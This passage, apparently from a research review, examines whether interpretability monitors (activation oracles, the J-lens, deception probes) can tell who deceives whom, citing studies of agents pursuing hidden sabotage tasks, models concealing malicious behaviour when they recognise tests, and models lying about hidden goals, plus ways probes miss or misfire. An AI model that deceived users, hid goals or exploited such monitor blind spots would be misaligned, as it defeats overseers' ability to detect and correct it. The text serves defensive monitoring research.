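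In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training and reduced hallucinations, but still found them frequent. They also tested asking each question ten times. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. Keeping only the answers on which at least 80% of samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. This check filters out random errors but not systematic ones. If an oracle always prefers the more plausible arrangement, such as a doctor treating a lawyer rather than the reverse, all ten samples may agree on the wrong one.

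The methods differ most in what researchers have to specify in advance.

| Method | What researchers must specify | What it can express | How they can detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional probes | Words in each category, and one relation per category | Pairs of a name and an attribute | Compare with known facts; swap tags and see whether the model's answer changes |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | Concepts and the form of the code | Any structure built into the code | Shuffle activations; leave out word pairs |
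| Fitted tensor products | Fillers, roles and a parser that assigns them | All filler–role pairs in the chosen scheme | Put the formula's output into the model; leave out pairs |
| Quadratic probes | Labels for the relation or combination | One relation or combination per probe | Test on new combinations |
| Activation oracles | A question | Any answer in words | Repeat the question; compare with a model that sees only the text |
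| Natural language autoencoders | Nothing about the content | Any description in words | Compare neighbouring tokens; reconstruct the activation |

### Does a strong decoder read the answer or compute it?

A powerful decoder might infer a proposition that the language model never represented. It could do this in two ways, which require different controls.

The decoder's answer may come from its own training rather than from the activations it reads. Training could have taught it Mexico's currency, but not which of two invented people lives in Peru. Feng and colleagues paired names and attributes at random, so knowledge of the world couldn't help their probes. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar safeguard in the secret-word task. The secret was in neither the text nor the training data of the oracle, which was trained only on the original model. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases,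 compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. By contrast, in one audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of the hidden knowledge it revealed may have come from its own weights.

The decoder may also reconstruct the text from the activations and then infer the answer from that text. Testing with random facts doesn't rule this out, because the text states them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for this with 54 neutral phrases that occurred in a model's reasoning both when a problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information. The activations differed between the two conditions, but the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, so it seems to have relied on the words. The activations at those phrases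 may also not have encoded whether the problem was complete, which a probe trained on them could have tested.

Propositional probes are less exposed to this problem because their matching step applies one fixed function to two activations at a time. That function is too simple to parse a sentence, but it can pick up shortcuts such as order.

Limiting the decoder's power may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) compared linear, quadratic and deep probes on the summary vector of an image, with one probe for each of 49 objects. Linear probes did worst, while quadratic probes did almost as well as deep networks with three million parameters. But a quadratic probe can do some of the combining itself, as in the earlier example with two clauses, so its success doesn't show that the network had combined the agents with the verbs.

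A decoder can compute conclusions of its own without causing a problem if we only want to know what a text says. But such a conclusion would mislead us if we want to know whether the model itself represents that it is deceiving the user.

Researchers could help tell these cases apart by swapping the tags of two names, as Feng and colleagues did, and checking whether the decoder's output and the model's answer switch. If both switch, they depend on the same information. If only the model's answer switches, the decoder is relying on something else, such as word order.

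## Can a concept-level monitor tell who is doing what to whom?

The decoders in the last section output whole propositions. Most monitors that developers use or test check for a single property instead, such as deception. Whether a single property is enough depends on what the monitor is for.

### What developers monitor

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites production probes that combine activations from several layers, including one that defends against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The paper's own probes monitor AI agents for sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, a set of test environments, an agent has an ordinary task and sometimes also a hidden one that the user didn't ask for. The best probes separated steps of the hidden task from honest steps with an AUROC of 0.987. The strongest language model monitoring the agent's actions reached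 0.977 and cost much more to run.

Anthropic has developed a tool that needs no labelled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in the activation at token $t$ affects the final activations at that token and all later ones. They average the result over tokens and a thousand texts:

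$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The model's output matrix $W_U$ turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a lens direction $v_w$ for one token $w$. Ignoring a normalization step, the lens scores each token by $v_w \cdot h_\ell$, and researchers read the tokens with the highest scores.

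Only a few lens directions are strongly active at a time. The J-space is the set of vectors that a few lens directions can add up to. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it works like a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a shared store that many mental processes can read.

In safety tests, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output didn't mention them. It also listed "fake" and "fictional" when the model apparently recognized a test, and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed. For a model trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick".

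Gurnee and colleagues leave the question of binding open. If the lens lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we know these concepts are present but not how the model relates them. They think the model may well assign roles to its concepts in ways the lens can't show. They also don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, because well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space and some plans involve concepts without a single-token name.

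The lens is a set of linear readouts, so the earlier result about sums of bound pairs applies to it. In such a sum, "deceives" adds the same amount to a given token's score in "the model deceives the user" as in "the user deceives the model". The scores for "model" and "user" may differ between the two sentences if a noun's agent and patient vectors align differently with its lens direction. But the list would contain the same words, and nothing in it would identify the agent.

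### Which targets depend on roles

A monitor that checks whether a text concerns nerve agents needs little information about roles. The topic is the same whether a chemist sells one to a general or a general sells one to a chemist. The verb matters more, since a request to make a nerve agent is very different from a request to destroy one. But a linear probe can detect a verb and a topic together in a single clause.

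Other targets depend on roles entirely.

| Target | Should raise an alarm | Same concepts, no alarm about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The model deceives the user | The user deceives the model |
| Blackmail | The model threatens the engineer | The engineer threatens the model |
| Loss of oversight | The model switches off the monitor | The monitor switches off the model |

A monitor that detects only the concepts gives the two sentences in each row about the same score. If developers raise the threshold to avoid false alarms from the right-hand column, they also miss cases in the middle column.

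### Testing the workspace for roles

In November 2026, Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space contains the role information that a concept-level monitor would need. They used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, and only the last was instruction-tuned. They gave each model 2,400 sentences, grouped into 600 families of four. The nouns came in three pairs: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger.

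Within a family, one target noun is either the agent or the patient, and comes either first or second. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model who had done the action and compared the probabilities of the two nouns. The table shows their worked example, in which "doctor" is the target. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer".

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds |
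|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | Patient | −2.38 |

Dawlah and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the target's role from the activation at the end of the sentence, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. They compared probes on the full residual stream, its J-space part (the best fit using 16 lens directions), the remainder, and a random 16-dimensional subspace. Chance is 0.5.

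| Model | Full stream | J-space part | Remainder | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.587 | 0.984 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.573 | 0.949 | 0.589 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.574 | 0.974 | 0.590 |

The accuracy on the full stream implies that the models have combined position and voice by this layer. The doctor is the agent when it comes first in an active sentence or second in a passive one, so role is the XOR of position and voice. No linear probe can read this XOR from a sum of separate codes for word positions and voice. The active and passive sentences make up a quarter of the set, so a probe at chance on them could score at most 0.875 overall. The full stop must therefore encode more than word positions, although other experiments suggest it encodes mainly those.

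The J-space contains little of this information. Its low score is partly due to its size, since random 16-dimensional subspaces also scored poorly, but it scored slightly lower than they did. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the J-space part uses a different set of 16 directions for each activation, while the random subspace stays the same. Nonlinear probes and other regularization settings didn't change the ranking.

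Timing may also matter. The probes read activations from the sentence, which came before the question, so those activations couldn't depend on the question. Gurnee and colleagues found that the same information can be inside or outside the J-space depending on what the model has to do with it. The agent might therefore enter the J-space only when the model needs to name it.

### Steering along a role direction

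Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. For each noun, they computed the average gradient of its answer score minus its rival's, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases that difference. They then added a multiple of this gradient to the activation or subtracted it. On Gemma-3-12B, this raised the noun's log-odds by 0.94 or lowered them by 0.99, while a random direction changed them by 0.01. Gemma-3-27B-IT also responded in both directions, but Qwen did not.

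To separate a change in what the model reports from a change in binding, they looked at the gap in log-odds between agent and patient sentences. If $\Delta G_+$ and $\Delta G_-$ are the changes in this gap when the vector is added and subtracted, the binding score is

$$BS = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta G_+ + \Delta G_-)$$

A positive score means the gap shrinks. As a control, Dawlah and colleagues used the direction of a noun that wasn't in the sentence. At the strongest setting on Gemma-3-27B-IT, the score was −0.181 for the role direction and −0.216 for the control. On the other two models, the scores were closer to zero and again no better than the control's. They conclude that the workspace can influence what a model reports about roles, but they found no sign that it influences how the model binds them.

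But the score would miss many real changes in binding. In the worked example, the average log-odds are 8.56 for agent sentences and −1.69 for patient sentences, so the gap is 10.25. If steering adds 1 to both averages, the gap stays the same and the score is zero. When the rest of the network responds linearly, adding a constant vector always shifts both averages equally, even if the vector is the one the model uses to represent roles. The score can be positive only if the response is nonlinear, for instance because the log-odds for one answer are already so high that steering can't raise them.

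The fitted direction could also just make the model more likely to output "doctor". It is an average gradient of answer scores, much like a lens direction, so it may change the answer without changing which person the model represents as the agent.

The researchers' check on their editing method also failed. They swapped the J-lens components of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the other noun. The probability changed by at most 0.0048, far below the 0.05 minimum for passing. They accept that the steering edits may have been too weak to affect the binding.

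### Removing the workspace

The third experiment removed the ten most active lens directions from an activation. It compared the effect on questions about roles with the effect on a recall task, in which the model had to identify the participant who matched a professional cue. The recall task controls for the possibility that the edit just erases the nouns.

On Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the lens directions at the target noun's own token lowered accuracy on role questions from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on recall was still 92%. Relative to recall, the model lost an additional 27.5% of its margin on role questions, compared with 0.6% when a random subspace of the same size was removed. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Removing the lens directions at the end of the sentence did not have this effect.

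Qwen showed no clear damage at either token. Gemma-3-12B had an additional loss of 27.3% at the noun, but this is hard to interpret because removing random directions also caused a 10.1% loss, and the model's two tasks weren't equally difficult to begin with. Gemma-3-27B-IT, the one clear case, shows that the J-space can matter for binding. The reason only this model was affected is unclear, because it is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is also the only one with instruction tuning.

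### Probes that get new nouns backwards

The probes were near-perfect only on nouns in their training data. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two noun pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full stream and 0.320 for the J-space. At the noun's own token, accuracy was 0.594 to 0.644 for the full stream and 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space.

As we saw earlier, a probe on a tensor product also fails to transfer to new nouns, so the models may still represent the roles of new nouns well. But if the differences between the nouns in each pair are perpendicular, the predicted accuracy is 0.5. The probe scored 0.283, so it systematically gets the roles backwards.

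Word vectors could in principle produce this result if those differences point in partly opposite directions. For all three tests to reverse, each pair's difference would have to point away from what the probe learned from the other two. That would be surprising in three different models and also in random subspaces, where accuracy on Gemma-3-12B was 0.313 to 0.330. Dawlah and colleagues blame the probing set-up but don't identify the fault. Repeating the analysis with shuffled role labels would help, because any score that stayed well below 0.5 would have to come from how the data were split.

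### Whose deception does a deception probe detect?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for deception probes. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the beginning of a statement, such as "The blue whale is the", that is the same in both conditions. The probe learns to tell the two conditions apart.

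This training set contains no honest text about someone else's deception. The word "deceptive" appears in only one of the two conditions, so a probe could do well by detecting the topic of deception. Natarajan and colleagues note that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, but they don't give a rate. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

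A probe may also detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often such a probe would appear to be right. If a model lies at rate $d_H$ when told to be honest and $d_D$ when told to deceive, and both instructions are equally common, a perfect detector of the instruction agrees with a perfect lie detector in a share of cases equal to

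$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_H) + d_D\big]$$

If the model follows both instructions 95% of the time, this figure is also 95%. High accuracy on such data can't distinguish the two kinds of probe.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated them by giving models false personas, such as a flat-earther. They first compared false answers from the persona with true answers from the ordinary assistant, then put both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. The table shows the AUROC for four linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

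| What the probe's training data contrasted | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

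The first three probes seem to have partly learned whether the model was following its instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe themselves, on data that included true answers that disobeyed an instruction. Its success shows that a linear probe can avoid a confusion if its developers know about it and balance the training data to prevent it.

### False alarms

A false-positive rate applies only to the kind of honest text used to measure it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set the probe thresholds in *Did you lie?* so that 1% of answers to general instructions triggered an alarm. The rate for honest summaries of a fraud trial may be different.

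The threshold is easy to get wrong. An earlier deception probe reportedly had a recall of 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that its code had calibrated the threshold on single tokens instead of whole answers, and correcting this lowered the recall to 73.2%. On models trained to conceal a habit or a belief, the same kind of probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52, close to guessing.

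Hollinsworth and colleagues come closer to separating a model's own deception from the topic of deception. They tested two differently trained models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same words are a lie from one model and honest from the other. Their probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The topic can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

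Even these rates would produce many false alarms if lies were rare. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 denials the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies and flag about 3,000 honest denials, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. The 3% false-positive rate comes from honest statements by a model about itself. A monitor for agents that read emails, news and court records needs a separate false-positive rate for honest text about other people's deception.

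### Can the context supply the missing role?

A defender of concept-level monitors can reply that the role can be inferred from which token is being read and who is speaking, so the monitor doesn't need to find it in the activation. If the user asks for a recipe and "trick" appears in the lens as the model starts to answer, the model is most likely the one doing the tricking. Gurnee and colleagues found the warning signs in their misaligned models this way, at the start of replies to ordinary prompts.

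When the conversation is about deception, whose turn a concept appears in is a weaker guide to who is deceiving whom. The model may write "your landlord lied to you" in its own turn. Gurnee and colleagues also found that after post-training, the assistant's reactions already appear in the J-space while the model is processing the user's message. "Manipulation" at one of the user's tokens could therefore represent either suspected manipulation by the user or a possible plan to manipulate the user.

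The model's internal representation of who is speaking is no more dependable. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message. Only 13 of 25 open models clearly distinguished their own message in their activations, and only seven could reliably report which messages were theirs. A monitor can get the speaker from the chat format instead, but a probe's output may not reflect who is speaking.

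Where models do represent the speaker, they may do so relative to whose turn it is. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. If deception worked the same way, a probe for "the user deceives" trained only on the user's turns could misfire on the assistant's turns, like the probes for black and white pieces in Othello.

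Asking a question is a better way to specify the role. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", in which "you" refers to the agent. They then insert the answer "No" or "Yes" and subtract one probe score from the other. If the score is purely linear, the topic of the conversation adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. The difference can then vary between conversations only if the network has combined the answer with what happened earlier. An average of linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 on Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, so the network itself seems to combine them.

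But this method depends on the model interpreting the question correctly and having information about what it did. When Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for hidden goals, checking whether the model favored "Yes" or "No" worked about as well as their most powerful probe. In long tasks, general questions caused false alarms, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task.

Alternatively, a language model could read the text whenever a probe raises an alarm. It can usually tell who deceived whom if that information is in the text. It can't judge the hidden-goal denials, because the text is the same for both models. A probe can, and it doesn't need to identify the liar because only the speaker could be lying. Unspoken thoughts that involve several participants are harder. If the lens lists "user" and "deceive" while the model works silently, neither the text nor the list shows whether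 the model plans to deceive the user or suspects the user of deceiving it. Propositional probes or natural-language decoders might distinguish the two, if they can bind agents and patients reliably.

### Tests for a monitor

Developers can check for these failures before they rely on a monitor. The table gives a minimal set of tests for a monitor meant to detect when the model deceives someone.

| Test | Example | Failure it would reveal |
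|---|---|---|
| Role-swapped pairs | "The model misled the auditor" and "The auditor misled the model", in active and passive form | The monitor detects the concepts or the word order, not the roles |
| Unseen fillers | Training on "user" and "auditor", testing on "client" and invented names | The monitor has learned particular words |
| Several clauses | "The model misled the auditor and the engineer helped the user", with the clauses and agents swapped | The monitor can't match each agent with its verb |
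| Negation | "The model did not mislead the auditor" | The monitor ignores "not" |
| Honest reports | The model accurately summarizes a fraud trial | The monitor detects deception as a topic |

Each set should contain every noun in every role equally often, with the clauses in both orders. A linear probe can't solve this balanced version of the multi-clause test from a sum of bound pairs, but it can pass an unbalanced version by using a shortcut. The training data also need negated sentences, because truth probes trained only on affirmative sentences can give reversed answers on negated ones.

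Developers should fix the probe and its threshold before running the tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* similarly recommends scoring one frozen direction in all conditions and reporting its results beside those of probes refitted to each condition. Developers should also report the false-positive rate separately for each test, because an average can hide a complete failure on role-swapped pairs. If a monitor raises no alarm on $n$ independent honest texts, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about $3/n$, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 such texts with no alarms. Four versions of one sentence don't count as four independent texts, and three noun pairs allow only three tests of unseen fillers.

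A monitor has to judge what the model is doing, which written descriptions test only in part. The same tests can be run in an agent environment, where the monitored model sabotages a task in half of the runs and works honestly in the other half while another agent in the same conversation does the sabotage. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, so the honest runs need careful labelling. If the monitored model starts to play along with the saboteur, an alarm is correct.
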